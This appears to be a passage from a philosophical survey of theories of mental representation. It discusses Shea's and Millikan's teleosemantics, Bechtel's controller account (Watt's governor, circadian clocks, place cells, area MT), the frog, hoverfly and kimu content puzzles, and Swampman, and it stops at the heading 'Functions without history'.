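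Condition (a) makes this worse because it requires every representation in the range to meet the other conditions. If the range includes dances that no bee has yet performed, the dances bees have performed don't qualify either. Shea can't avoid the problem by confining the theory to simple organisms, since he means it to cover bees. Artiga adds that even a frog's signal represents food at a particular time, and it can't have correlated with that time before. The obvious repair is to apply (c) to the mapping rule, so that dances in general must have carried information about the locations the rule assigns to them. Infotel-semantics would then combine reading 4 (correspondence of the system) with past covariation.

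Shea has since developed a broader theory, varitel semantics. Sánchez writes in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that it supplements teleosemantics with two features that don't depend on history: robustness and relations that a system can exploit. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, Shea still regards the explanatory connection between correct representation and successful behaviour as key to a theory of content.

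### Information in Millikan's later work

Millikan's more recent writings give the producer a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in *Beyond Concepts* she argues that Normally produced representations always carry natural information about their contents. Her notion of natural information is weaker than Dretske's indication. The encyclopedia leaves open whether her original theory needs an additional claim about information.

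By itself, the new claim is only a small concession to Shea. It covers only representations that the producer makes in the Normal way, so a hoverfly's signal about a pebble, or a belief that is true by accident, needn't carry information about its content. Millikan's account of accuracy also seems unchanged, since in Bar-On's notes an accurate representation is still one that corresponds to the world in the way that the mechanisms using it require.

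Millikan comes closer to Shea when she answers an objection that Neander pressed. An infected fly would harm a frog, and a nearby crow might eat the frog. Since snapping benefited ancestral frogs only when neither danger was present, Millikan's theory seems to give the frog's signal an absurdly specific content, *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on. Millikan replies that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that map onto such conditions. To have that function, the system would have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing at the eye carries that information.

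According to this reply, the information available to the producer limits what a signal can represent. The consumer's success isn't enough to give the signal a content that its producer had no means of detecting.

Millikan's reply, though, works only if information about healthy food requires selective covariation, with infected food among the alternatives. This is a stricter notion of information than Shea's. Suppose a small dark moving dot appears on a frog's retina on 100 of 1,000 occasions, and that 45 of these dots come from healthy flies and 5 from infected ones. On the other 900 occasions, a healthy fly is nearby 9 times and an infected one once. P(healthy fly | dot) is then 0.45, while P(healthy fly | no dot) is 0.01, so in Shea's sense the dot carries the information that a healthy fly is present. Yet the dot appears for five-sixths of the healthy flies and five-sixths of the infected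 ones, so it does not distinguish between them.

### A precondition of selection or a part of content

Covariation might be necessary for selection to give signals their functions even if, as Mann and Pain hold, it does not constitute content. Similarly, hearts could not have evolved to pump blood without a supply of oxygen, but receiving oxygen is not part of what it is to have that function. On infotel-semantics, by contrast, carrying information is itself part of what makes a state represent what it does.

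The two views disagree about what the male hoverflies' signal represents once the females have vanished from the meadow. If covariation is only a precondition of selection, the signal still represents females. If content requires condition (b), it no longer does, unless Shea lets the domain include the years when females were there. Yet it is natural to say that the males are now mistaken every time they chase a pebble, which implies that the signal still represents females. This is a reason to drop the requirement of present covariation, even for simple organisms.

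The scrubwrens' random calls are a better case for Shea, since selection could favour responding to them even though they had never covaried with predators. These calls could represent predators if covariation is merely what selection usually needs, but not if past covariation is part of what content is. It seems better to say that they don't represent predators.

Millikan could reach the same verdict through her account of producers. A mechanism that calls at random has sometimes called when a predator was near, but it was no more likely to call then than at other times. She could therefore deny that selection favoured it *for* calling when predators are near, much as she denies that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting uninfected food. Past covariation would then be necessary for content in signals of this kind because the producer's function requires it, and the definition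 of content need not mention it.

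## Bechtel's account: a representation is what a controller uses

In Millikan's theory, covariation matters because of a mechanism's history. A mechanism could hardly have acquired the function of signalling danger if its signals had never been more frequent when danger was near. Bechtel agrees with her that a state's user determines what the state represents, but in his later work he no longer asks how a mechanism came to exist. Without an appeal to selection, either his account needs another reason to require covariation, or a state can represent something without covarying with it.

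### Stand-ins

In his 1998 paper, Bechtel starts from the idea of a stand-in. A process that steers an animal around a rock can't take the rock itself as input, so it uses an internal state that stands in for the rock. The animal needs stand-ins only for the features of its surroundings that guide its behaviour, so it doesn't need a complete model of the world.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined this relation in 1980. In the letters used earlier, a state R designates a condition C relative to a process P if, when P takes R as input, P's behaviour depends on C. Because designation is relative to a process, a state that stands in for something in one process may stand in for nothing in another.

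Bechtel distinguishes what is represented, the representation, and its user. The representation carries information about a condition for a user, which uses it to act or to think about that condition. He agrees that carrying information is not sufficient for representation without a user.

Bechtel also accepts Millikan's claim that covariation is not necessary, citing the radiation alarm that has only given false alarms. This doesn't fit easily with his three components. If a representation must carry information for its user, and carrying information means covarying, the alarm should not qualify. Newell's definition raises the same difficulty, because what the staff do when the alarm sounds has never depended on whether there was a leak. In 1998 Bechtel resolves the conflict by making use the criterion for representation and keeping covariation only as a means of discovery.

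### The steam engine's governor

Bechtel's main example is a device that James Watt designed to keep a steam engine running at a constant speed. An engine that drives a row of sewing machines speeds up when workers disconnect some of them and slows down when they connect more. Watt's governor corrects this as follows:

1. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle at a speed proportional to its own.
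2. Two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends swing outwards and rise as the spindle turns faster.
3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve and partly closes the valve as the arms rise.
4. With less steam the engine slows, the arms fall, and the valve opens again.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does all this without representations, and that it is a better model of the mind than a digital computer. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to adjust the valve, adjust it and start again. Watt's device has no such sequence. Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so helps a system to behave appropriately, but he denied that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed.

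His first argument was that calling the angle a representation explains nothing, since standard explanations of the governor never use the word. Bechtel replies that the test is whether those explanations rely on a stand-in, whatever they call it. The governor's parts work on different physical principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the machinery set the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force sets the angle of the arms, and the linkage sets the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert speed into an angle, which a linkage can transmit.

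Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, a point Bechtel had already accepted. Van Gelder then denied that the two correlate at all. The arms take time to rise, so when the speed is changing, the angle lags behind it and the valve responds to a slightly outdated angle. Bechtel answered that any representation may lag behind its cause and that, as Millikan had shown, a state can represent something with which it never correlates. He hardly needed the second claim, because a lag only weakens a correlation, and a wide angle is still more probable when the engine is running fast.

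Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relation too subtle for the ordinary concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why a state can't stand in for something it also helps to change. A driver who looks at the speedometer and brakes is in a similar loop, since the needle's position depends on the car's speed and also leads the driver to change it.

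Bechtel suspects that many opponents of representations really object to only one format, sentence-like symbols that sit in memory until a rule operates on them. The governor has no such symbols, but a constantly changing angle can stand in for a speed just as a numeral can.

In 2021 Millikan endorsed Bechtel's conclusion about the governor, but she described the height of the arms as representing the pressure in the engine's cylinder, while he says it represents speed. When workers disconnect some of the sewing machines, the engine speeds up even if the steam pressure has not changed, and the governor has to close the valve. Bechtel's description therefore fits Millikan's theory better than her own does, because on her theory the content should be the condition that explains why closing the valve succeeded, which is the engine's excessive speed.

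### Whether the equations are enough

Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, distinguishes the claim that cognitive systems contain no representations from the claim that we can explain such systems without mentioning any. Opponents of representation tend to conflate the two. Using a definition close to Millikan's, with a producer, a consumer and a function, he finds reason to reject the first claim but thinks the second may be true. On this view, the governor's arms may meet the definition of a representation even though an engineer needs only the governor's equations to know how it behaves.

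Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, replies with an analysis that he credits to Nielsen. Let φ be the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the engine, *n* the gearing, *g* gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* the friction at the hinges. One of the two equations that describe the governor gives the acceleration of the arms:

d²φ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos φ sin φ − (*g*/*l*) sin φ − *r* (dφ/dt)

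Solving it for ω gives the speed of the engine in terms of the arms:

ω = (1/*n*) √[ (d²φ/dt² + (*g*/*l*) sin φ + *r* (dφ/dt)) / (cos φ sin φ) ]

The angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the speed exactly, even when the angle alone lags behind. Suppose *n* is 1 and the arms are half a metre long, so that *g*/*l* is 9.8/0.5, or 19.6. If the arms are steady at 45 degrees, their velocity and acceleration are zero, and ω is the square root of 19.6/cos 45°, or about 5.3 radians per second (50 revolutions a minute). Then suppose the load drops and the engine speeds up to 6.3 radians per second (60 revolutions a minute) before the arms have moved. The angle is still 45 degrees, but the arms are now accelerating upwards at about 6.0 radians per second squared. Putting that acceleration into the equation gives the correct value of ω, 6.3.

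Bechtel concludes that the equations describe the content of the arms' movements and so are compatible with a representational account. He now thinks this answers van Gelder's point about the lag much better than his earlier appeal to Millikan did.

But an observer who can measure all three quantities may have more information than the valve uses. The linkage sets the valve's opening by the angle alone, so just after the load drops, the valve lets through as much steam as it would at a steady 50 revolutions a minute. If content depends on use, it seems more accurate to say that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed, as Bechtel did in 1998. He could reply that the vehicle is the arms' movement over time rather than their position at an instant. Even at the same angle, the valve is closing when the arms are rising and opening when they are falling, so the direction of movement affects the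 user.

Nielsen's analysis also does little to answer Chemero's doubt. If the equations already contain the content, one can still ask what calling it content adds. A better answer is that the representational description applies more widely than the equations. An engineer might replace the arms with a sensor whose voltage rises with the engine's speed, and connect it to a motor that closes the valve. The equation for the arms would no longer apply. But the new governor, like the old one, would work because it contains something that stands in for the speed in a form that can move the valve.

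### Controllers and plants

By 2011 the governor had become Bechtel's model for representation in general. The part of a system that regulates the rest is the controller, and the part it regulates is the plant. In the steam engine, the arms and linkage belong to the controller, while the valve, flywheel and machinery belong to the plant. When a controller is functioning correctly, some of its internal operations are representations, because they carry information about the plant, or about outside conditions that affect it, and the controller uses this information to regulate the plant.

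Some critics agree that it helps *us* to think of the arms as a representation, but deny that the machine itself contains one. Bechtel answers that whether a part is a controller doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. To regulate a plant in response to some condition, a part must be connected to both the condition and the plant, and Bechtel takes representation to require these same two connections. A critic could accept both connections and still think the word "representation" unnecessary, but would then disagree with Bechtel very little about how the machine works.

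On this account, representations are far older than brains. Living things must keep taking in matter and energy to rebuild themselves in changing surroundings. An organism without controllers could survive only where its environment supplied exactly what it needed and removed its waste at the right time. Even bacteria that swim towards food have quite complex control systems.

On Bechtel's account, a system can be a controller whatever its history. In 1998 he still based functions on selection, but in 2011 he counted doing without selection as an advantage over Millikan's theory. If a control pathway spread through a population by chance and not because it was useful, its states would still represent, because whether something is a representation depends on the role it plays now.

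Without a history of selection or design to appeal to, Bechtel needs another basis for saying when a controller functions correctly. The 2011 paper relies mostly on what the regulated activities need to be effective. Whether functions require a history is a separate debate, but a theory that refers only to present roles can't rely on selection to bring in past covariation. If it requires covariation, it has to do so explicitly.

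### The body's clock

Bechtel's biological example is the circadian clock, an internal mechanism with a cycle of about 24 hours. Fruit flies emerge from their pupal cases at dawn, and chipmunks forage when they are least likely to meet predators. Such activities stay roughly on schedule even when researchers remove daylight, temperature changes and other outside cues.

The mechanism is a feedback loop inside individual cells. In 1990 researchers proposed a simple version for fruit flies, in which a gene called *period* leads to the production of a protein, PER:

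1. While there is little PER in the cell's nucleus, the gene is active and PER builds up in the surrounding cytoplasm.
2. Some of the PER enters the nucleus, where it suppresses the gene.
3. Production falls, and the existing PER gradually breaks down.
4. With less PER in the nucleus, the gene becomes active again.

Later work showed that PER acts through other proteins and that mammals have a similar loop. The central clock in mammals is the suprachiasmatic nucleus (SCN), a small brain region above where the optic nerves cross. When researchers separated mouse SCN cells from one another, the cells' periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. In an intact SCN, signals between the cells synchronize them, and a mouse's daily activity is far more regular than its separated cells would be.

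A regular oscillation isn't enough to make something a clock in Bechtel's sense, because most oscillating processes in organisms carry no information about any cycle outside the body. Bechtel therefore also looks for evidence of what affects the SCN and what the SCN affects.

The first concerns entrainment, the process by which an outside cycle adjusts an inner one. Light reaches cells in the retina that contain the pigment melanopsin, and a direct nerve pathway connects the retina to the SCN. There, light increases the activity of two of the mammalian versions of *period*. This normally keeps the clock in step with day and night, so its state carries information about the time of day.

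To find out whether the body uses that information, researchers destroyed the SCN in rats. The rats lost their daily rhythms of drinking, movement and release of the hormone corticosterone. Transplanting SCN tissue from healthy rats restored the rhythm of movement but not the hormonal rhythms. When the donor was a mutant whose daily rhythm had a different period, the recipient's behaviour followed the donor's period. In hamsters, a transplant restored rhythmic behaviour even when a capsule prevented it from forming nerve connections, which suggests that some of its effects depend on chemical signals.

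Other organs have their own clocks, which the SCN coordinates. Researchers once thought of these clocks as slaves of the SCN, until they found that liver and lung tissue could keep a rhythm on its own for at least 20 cycles. Bechtel prefers to compare the SCN and these clocks to a conductor and an orchestra. The SCN is the central controller, and the clocks in other organs are controllers of their own systems, which are the plants.

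The clock also shows how a controller can use a state that does not covary with what it represents. Suppose an animal in constant darkness has a clock with a period of 24.5 hours. The clock loses half an hour a day, so after 24 days it is 12 hours behind, and its daytime state occurs at night. After 48 days it is a full day behind and briefly right again. Over those 48 days, the probability that it is day is about 0.5 whichever state the clock is in, so the clock has not covaried with the time of day.

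Bechtel notes that the oscillations continue when entrainment fails. He holds that they still represent the time of day, because the rest of the body needs that information to time its activities well. On this view, the clock of an animal kept in the dark misrepresents the time, and its errors explain why the animal is active at unsuitable hours. This counts against reading 1 (present covariation), unless a defender of that reading also counts covariation from the days when the animal could see the sun.

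### Whether the control account brings covariation back

So far the 2011 account looks like reading 3 (the function of covarying). A controller's states must carry information when the controller works properly, but they may fail to at any given time. Bechtel points out that many controllers also use emulators, internal models that represent the plant when no direct signal from it is available.

He then adds a stronger condition in a note, that a controller shouldn't be credited with representing the plant if the plant's operations *never* affect the controller's. This is hard to reconcile with his 1998 statement that a state could represent something with which it never covaried. Suppose a fitter connects a new governor's arms to the steam valve but mistakenly drives the spindle from a nearby windmill. When the wind blows, the arms rise and the valve closes. On the 1998 account, the arms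 represent the engine's speed, usually wrongly, because that is how the device uses their angle. On the 2011 account, they don't represent it, because the engine's speed has never affected them.

An engineer might well say that the governor has the speed wrong. But that judgment probably relies on the purpose of Watt's design, which isn't available to a theory that ignores history. The present connections don't support the judgment either, since only the windmill moves the arms. The valve still needs information about the engine's speed, however, and a need of this kind gave the clock its content in the dark. Bechtel can hold that what the regulated system needs determines the content of a controller's states, but that those states are representations only if they have been connected at some time with the thing represented. The clock meets that condition if light has ever set it, and the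 misconnected governor does not.

This condition is weaker than past covariation. If it extends from the plant to outside conditions, as seems natural, it distinguishes between two radiation alarms. An alarm with a working sensor in a building that never leaks has never covaried with leaks, but it is usually silent partly because the low level of radiation affects its sensor. An alarm with a disconnected sensor has no link with radiation. Both alarms represent leaks on the 1998 account, but only the first does on the later one.

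The condition also has a drawback. The smoke alarm whose engineer connected two wires the wrong way round would not represent smoke until someone repaired it, so none of its alarms before then would be false. Bechtel could accept this and say that the alarm is simply broken. Millikan does not have to, because her account relies on history instead of the real connection that Bechtel requires, so she can appeal to what the engineer intended.

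### Place cells

Neuroscientists rarely discuss what representation is, but Bechtel thinks their usual method, recording responses to stimuli, assumes something like Dretske's view. The research doesn't always begin with recordings, however. In the nineteenth century, before anyone could record from single cells, David Ferrier and Hermann Munk used lesions to try to find the part of the brain responsible for vision. Ferrier placed it in the angular gyrus and Munk in the occipital lobe, and later work supported Munk. Researchers could then ask which part of the visual area corresponded to which part of the visual field. The first map, from 1893, reversed the correspondence.

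Recordings can start a line of research, as they did with the hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from 76 hippocampal neurons in freely moving rats. Eight of them fired only or mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the testing platform and facing a particular way. Researchers later called such neurons place cells and took them to be part of an inner map.

Bechtel (2013) argues in *Investigating Neural Representations* that this description was a hypothesis that guided later work. If the cells represent places, something must supply the information the brain uses to work out where the animal is, and something must use the result for navigation. Looking for both led researchers to other types of neuron, including head-direction cells, boundary cells, and grid cells. Grid cells fire at locations that form a regular pattern across the animal's surroundings.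 Together, these types of neuron seem to let the brain work out an animal's position from how far and in which directions it has moved.

Researchers also had to reconsider what place cells represent. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* describes a debate over whether they represent the animal's current location or the direction in which it intends to move. The two are easy to confuse when the animal follows a fixed route. Suppose a rat runs along a corridor 40 times, turning left at the end on 20 runs and right on the other 20. One cell fires in the corridor on 18 of the left-turn runs and 3 of the right-turn runs, and it never fires anywhere else in the maze. It covaries with that location, since it fires there on 21 of 40 runs, or 53 per cent. It also covaries with the coming turn, since it fires before 90 per cent of left turns and 15 per cent of right turns. If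 all 40 runs had ended in a left turn, researchers could not have detected the covariation with the turn from the recordings.

They also cannot settle which of the two the rest of the brain uses. One process might use the cell's firing to track the rat's location, and another might use it to prepare the turn. On Bechtel's account, the firing could then stand in for different things in different processes, as Newell's definition allows.

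Place cells also fire in sequence before and after a rat runs along a path, when it isn't in the corresponding places. If the cells represented only the current location, all this firing would misrepresent where the rat is. Researchers have instead linked it with anticipation and recall. The cells' tuning to place during earlier runs suggests which path a sequence concerns, but whether the rat is planning or remembering depends on what effects the sequence then has.

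The success of this research doesn't show that Bechtel's theory of representation is true. Richmond argues that talk of representation helps scientists use the structure of one domain as a model of another. His example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion, which helps them work out how the part moves. Similarly, neuroscientists who think of hippocampal cells as a map know which relations among the cells to look for. Richmond thinks we can explain why such talk is useful without deciding what a representation is.

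Bechtel argues that neuroscientists are committed to representations, and don't just use the term to redescribe mechanisms they already understand. He is right that the idea came before much of the evidence and guided the search for it, but a model that was merely useful would have done so too. Stronger evidence for his view comes from experiments in which altering a signal changes behaviour as a change in the world would.

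### Motion and area MT

Bechtel counts research by Kenneth Britten and his colleagues on area MT, part of a monkey's visual cortex, among the most impressive demonstrations of what a brain region represents. They combined evidence about the perception of motion from single-cell recordings, lesions, and microstimulation, in which an electrode passes a small current into the tissue.

In experiments of this kind, a monkey watches a display of moving dots and reports which way they seem to move. Some of the dots move in the same direction and the rest move at random. By varying the proportion, the experimenter can make the motion obvious or nearly impossible to detect. Recordings show that many MT cells fire most for motion in a particular direction. This tuning, like the tuning of other cells to edges, doesn't show whether any other part of the brain uses the activity.

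Lesions to MT impair the perception of motion, which shows that the monkey's judgments depend on the area. But a lesion removes cells with every preference at once, so it doesn't show what the firing of any one group of cells contributes. A lesion could also disrupt a judgment by cutting fibres that only pass through the area.

Microstimulation is a more specific test. The experimenter finds a site where the cells respond most strongly to, for example, upward motion, and stimulates it while the monkey watches an ambiguous display. If later stages of processing use activity at this site as a stand-in for upward motion, the monkey should report upward motion more often. If they don't use it, or use it for something else, we have no reason to expect this particular change.

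In an invented example, the monkey must answer "up" or "down" on 200 trials in which the dots have no overall direction. It answers "up" on 50 of the 100 trials without stimulation and on 70 of the 100 trials with it. Since no trial has overall upward motion, the extra activity doesn't covary with upward motion on these trials. Yet it changes the monkey's answers as some real upward motion would. The activity is naturally described as misrepresenting the dots as moving upwards, which is possible because the later stages use it in the same way as before.

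Another possible explanation is that the current biases the monkey towards a particular response, such as looking at the upper of two targets, without affecting how it judges the motion. An experimenter could check by changing which response means "up". If the effect depends on the meaning of the response rather than the movement, it probably arises before the monkey selects a movement.

Someone could in principle stimulate sites without recording from them first, and infer what each one represents from the monkey's answers. In practice, experimenters use the recordings to predict that stimulation will produce "up" at one site and "down" at another, and a match between the predicted and actual effects is much harder to explain as a side effect of the current. Knowing the tuning also helps them choose the task, since an experimenter who didn't know that MT cells respond to motion would have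 had little reason to ask the monkey about it.

In 2011, Bechtel could cite only covariation as evidence that one signal in the circadian clock is a representation. SCN cells reach their peak activity at more widely spread times when days are long, so the combined electrical rhythm of the whole SCN is stronger when days are short. He calls this a possible encoding of day length, which animals need to track for seasonal activities. To show that the strength of the rhythm represents day length for them, researchers would have to find a seasonal process that responds to it, and then change the strength while keeping day length the same.

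## Whether function settles which content a state has

Experiments like those on area MT can show that the rest of the brain uses a signal, and roughly what for. A theory of content also has to specify exactly what the signal is about. If covariation doesn't settle that, functions must, and philosophers usually test whether functions can do so with the example of a frog catching flies. When a small, dark, moving object crosses the frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. Most such objects near a pond are flies, and flies feed the frog. The firing might therefore mean that a small, dark, moving object, a fly, or food is in a certain direction.

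### Three contents for one signal

Jerry Fodor argued that functions can't decide between these contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument comes to this:

1. Assume, unrealistically, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and all small dark moving things are flies.
2. Snapping at flies then helped ancestral frogs exactly as often as snapping at small dark moving things, because they were the same snaps.
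3. Selection therefore favoured detecting the one as much as detecting the other.
4. The frog's visual system has no more claim to the function of detecting flies than to that of detecting small dark moving things.

Both Neander and Millikan can reject step 3, because two properties that always occur together may still have different effects, and what selection favours depends on effects. But they look at different effects. Neander looks at which properties make the cells fire. Darkness and movement do, while nutritional value doesn't, so on her view the signal represents a small dark moving thing. Her view still allows for error, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, but it implies that a healthy frog that snaps at a lead pellet is not mistaken.

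Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents frog food, because food is what made snapping worthwhile. Someone who thinks the signal represents small dark moving things might reply that most such things where frogs hunt are flies, so a frog that swallows one has probably swallowed a fly. They might add that a frog that swallows a pellet isn't malfunctioning, so there is little reason to call its signal false.

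Millikan responds that this explanation of success is statistical, but the theory needs a causal one. Suppose a frog swallows 100 small dark moving things, 80 of them flies and 20 of them pellets. The 80 per cent rate explains why the habit benefits the frog. It doesn't explain any one of the 80 meals, because the frog also swallowed something small, dark and moving the 20 times it got no food. She adds that the rival reading confuses malfunction with failure caused by outside conditions. A healthy frog can be wrong about a pellet, just as a healthy sperm can fail to meet an ovum.

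This reply works even on Fodor's assumption, since the nutrients, not the colour, would still keep the frog alive. It is less effective against Neander, who doesn't claim that darkness explains why the frog is nourished. She and Schulte argue that the science of vision needs contents like hers. In mainstream theories, the brain first represents an object's visible features and only afterwards what the object is good for.

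Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that catching a fly helps a frog only if the frog swallows it, and swallowing it helps only if the frog digests it. The frog's signal might then mean *stomach filler*, *source of nutrients* or even *reproduction enhancer*. He answers that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce as a component of a larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to circulate oxygen, because if oxygen fails to circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught the insect, even if the frog's stomach is diseased. Papineau concludes that the signal represents a flying insect.

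Specific functions settle which stage matters, but not how to describe what the frog catches. At the moment of capture, the same object is an insect, a piece of food and a small dark thing. Papineau excludes the last description because a frog gains nothing from catching a speck of dirt. But it gains nothing because dirt isn't nourishing, and nourishment belongs to one of the later stages that specific functions were meant to exclude. Neander, from whom Papineau borrowed the idea of specific functions, used it to argue that the frog's state represents a small dark thing.

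The three contents give different verdicts on what an experimenter might dangle in front of a healthy frog:

| Content | Defender | Fly | Dark scrap of meat | Lead pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Neander | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food | Millikan | Correct | Correct | False |
| Flying insect | Papineau | Correct | False | False |

### Contents that are too specific

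Millikan's appeal to what explains success also risks making contents too specific, as in Neander's objection about infected flies and nearby crows. Some interpreters count only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes those that Normally hold in its absence too, such as the presence of oxygen and gravity. This may also exclude the absence of crows, since there is usually no crow nearby whether or not a fly is passing. But the absence of infection still counts, because it is a feature of the fly.

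Millikan's answer is that the information reaching the producer limits what the signal can represent. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, tests this answer on the male hoverfly. Chasing a female benefited the male's ancestors only when she was fertile and survived long enough to reproduce, yet Millikan wants the signal to represent simply a female because, she argues, the signal carries information about sex but not about fertility.

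Suppose 50 female and 50 male hoverflies pass a male, and 45 of the females are fertile. His neural signal occurs for 40 of the females, 36 of them fertile, and for 10 of the males.

| Comparison | Probability given the signal | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile, among females | 36/40 = 0.90 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Female, among hoverflies | 40/50 = 0.80 | 50/100 = 0.50 |
| Fertile female, among hoverflies | 36/50 = 0.72 | 45/100 = 0.45 |

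Millikan relies on the first two rows. Martínez points to the third, where the signal does raise the probability of a fertile female. Millikan suggested to him that she could accept *fertile female* as the content if it went no further. He replies that most fertile females survive to reproduce, so the signal also raises the probability of a fertile female that will survive.

Millikan conceded more than she needed to. Her two comparisons suggest a rule of narrowing the class one property at a time and adding a property only if the signal makes it more probable within the class so far. The signal separates females from males but not fertile females from infertile ones, so the content is *female* and not *fertile female*. The third row adds both properties at once, which makes a difference due to sex look as if it were due to fertility.

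But the result depends on where the narrowing starts. Suppose the starting class is everything that looks the right size to a hoverfly, including pebbles and distant birds, and the signal occurs for all of these things. Within this class the signal doesn't make a female any more probable, so the content doesn't narrow to *female*. The frog raises the same problem. Food is more probable when the frog's cells fire than when they don't, but among small dark moving things firing doesn't make it more probable, because the cells fire at pellets as readily as at flies. A test strict enough to keep infection out of the content can therefore also keep food out, which leaves Neander's content. A weaker test like Shea's, which any increase in probability satisfies, lets in both food and the absence of infection.

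Millikan needs a reason to compare food with things in general and not just with pellets. The consumer can supply one, since the function of the frog's tongue-snapping is to get food. The consumer's needs would then determine which conditions are candidates for the content, and the producer's selective covariation would limit how specific the content can be. But this brings the input side back into the theory, because past covariation would help determine which content a signal's function gives it, as well as helping the signal acquire that function.

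Martínez imagines a creature that grabs anything orange and round nearby, which is usually a peach. Selection favoured this habit because a detectable property, being orange and round, kept occurring together with a useful one, being nutritious. They occurred together because peaches produce more peaches. Martínez takes the content to be the natural kind that unites the two properties, so the creature's state represents peaches and the frog's represents flies. This excludes both orange balls and *whatever is good for digestion* as contents. But frogs eat other insects too, and *frog food* is not obviously a natural kind. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga combines this approach with Millikan's and extends it to representations that don't refer to natural kinds.

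### Accepting more than one content

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, doubts that a theory must assign each representation a single content. He calls a theory semantically indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for two or more contents, and he argues that such a theory may be describing the representation correctly. He would judge the theory by how well it accounts for the contents people attribute, and by whether those contents set a standard of correctness, help us make sense of behaviour, and are conditions that the state indicates, as we expect of contents.

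*Fly* and *frog food* both work fairly well as contents for the frog's signal, since either makes sense of its snapping and the signal indicates both. They differ on whether the signal is accurate when the frog sees a scrap of meat. Philosophers who attribute these contents also disagree about that case, and Bergman thinks an indeterminate theory may be able to justify their conflicting attributions.

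Indeterminacy of this kind is tolerable only if it is limited. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan argues that uncertainty about what selection favoured is "local, not holistic". We may be unable to choose between *fly* and *food*, but neither history nor anatomy gives us reason to think that the frog's signal represents herons. The frog example doesn't help decide whether content requires covariation, because the signal covaries with all three usual candidates.

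### The kimu

The candidate contents differ much more in Pietroski's 1992 example of the kimu, creatures that are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. Kimu with the mechanism enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it takes the kimu away from the snorf.

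On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that absence made climbing the hill beneficial. Pietroski thinks B represents red. He points out that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, and that they might not recognise a snorf if they saw one. But the flag example shows only that red causes B, which isn't in dispute. Millikan can say that the kimu are mistaken about the flag, as she says frogs are about pellets. She also asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if a state could represent only what causes it, since nutritional value is invisible.

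Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. This isn't very persuasive, because people climb hills for the view, and cognitive scientists attribute contents to explain what an animal can do, not to show that its behaviour is reasonable.

Papineau gives a better reply. He argues that Pietroski encourages us to imagine more than his story contains. If B only sends the kimu uphill, we can naturally read it as *no predators that way*. We think of red because we picture a general-purpose visual system, whose states could also help the kimu find apples or avoid blood. In that case, Papineau says, B might well represent red even on a theory that looks at outputs, because these uses would share the presence of something red but no single benefit. But red alone doesn't feed the kimu, so such kimu would also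 need states that link red to apples in one case and to blood in another. What B represents therefore depends on the rest of the kimu's mind, as well as on what causes B and what B has done for their ancestors.

### Swampman

In a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, called Swampman. The copy talks and behaves so much like Davidson that Davidson's friends and family notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, and on the standard historical theories his brain states have no content.

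The conclusion that Swampman's states have no content is especially hard to accept if he is conscious. Many philosophers believe that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red whenever Davidson would in the same physical state. It then seems to Swampman that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. A defender of the historical account can deny that experience depends only on present physical state, or that conscious states must have content.

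Papineau grants that Swampman could have contents. He argues that his theory is about what representation is in the actual world, just as chemistry is about what water actually is, so an imaginary case can't refute it. He accepts that teleosemantics would be false if a Swampman really appeared. Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce representation to selected functions can't allow that representation is even possible without them.

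We also explain people's successes by what is true of them now. Swampman would find a beer in the fridge just as Davidson would, so it is unclear why it should matter that only Davidson has a history. Papineau responds with an analogy to watches. He thinks we would gain nothing by defining a watch as any portable thing that displays the time, whoever or whatever made it, because every actual watch has a designer and nobody can work out how one runs without asking what the designer meant the parts to do. This is a good reason to study the history of a representational system, but by itself it shows only that history is evidence of content, which is the status Bechtel gave covariation in 1998.

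*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online essay, treats the Swampman case as a choice between two notions that coincide except in extremely improbable events. One can base content on being well organised for a purpose, in which case Swampman's states have it, or on having been shaped for that purpose, in which case they don't. On some historical theories, he would soon have contents. Shea allows functions to come from learning, or from having contributed to an individual's own survival, so Swampman could begin to acquire them once he had learned to get around or eaten a few meals.

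### Functions without history

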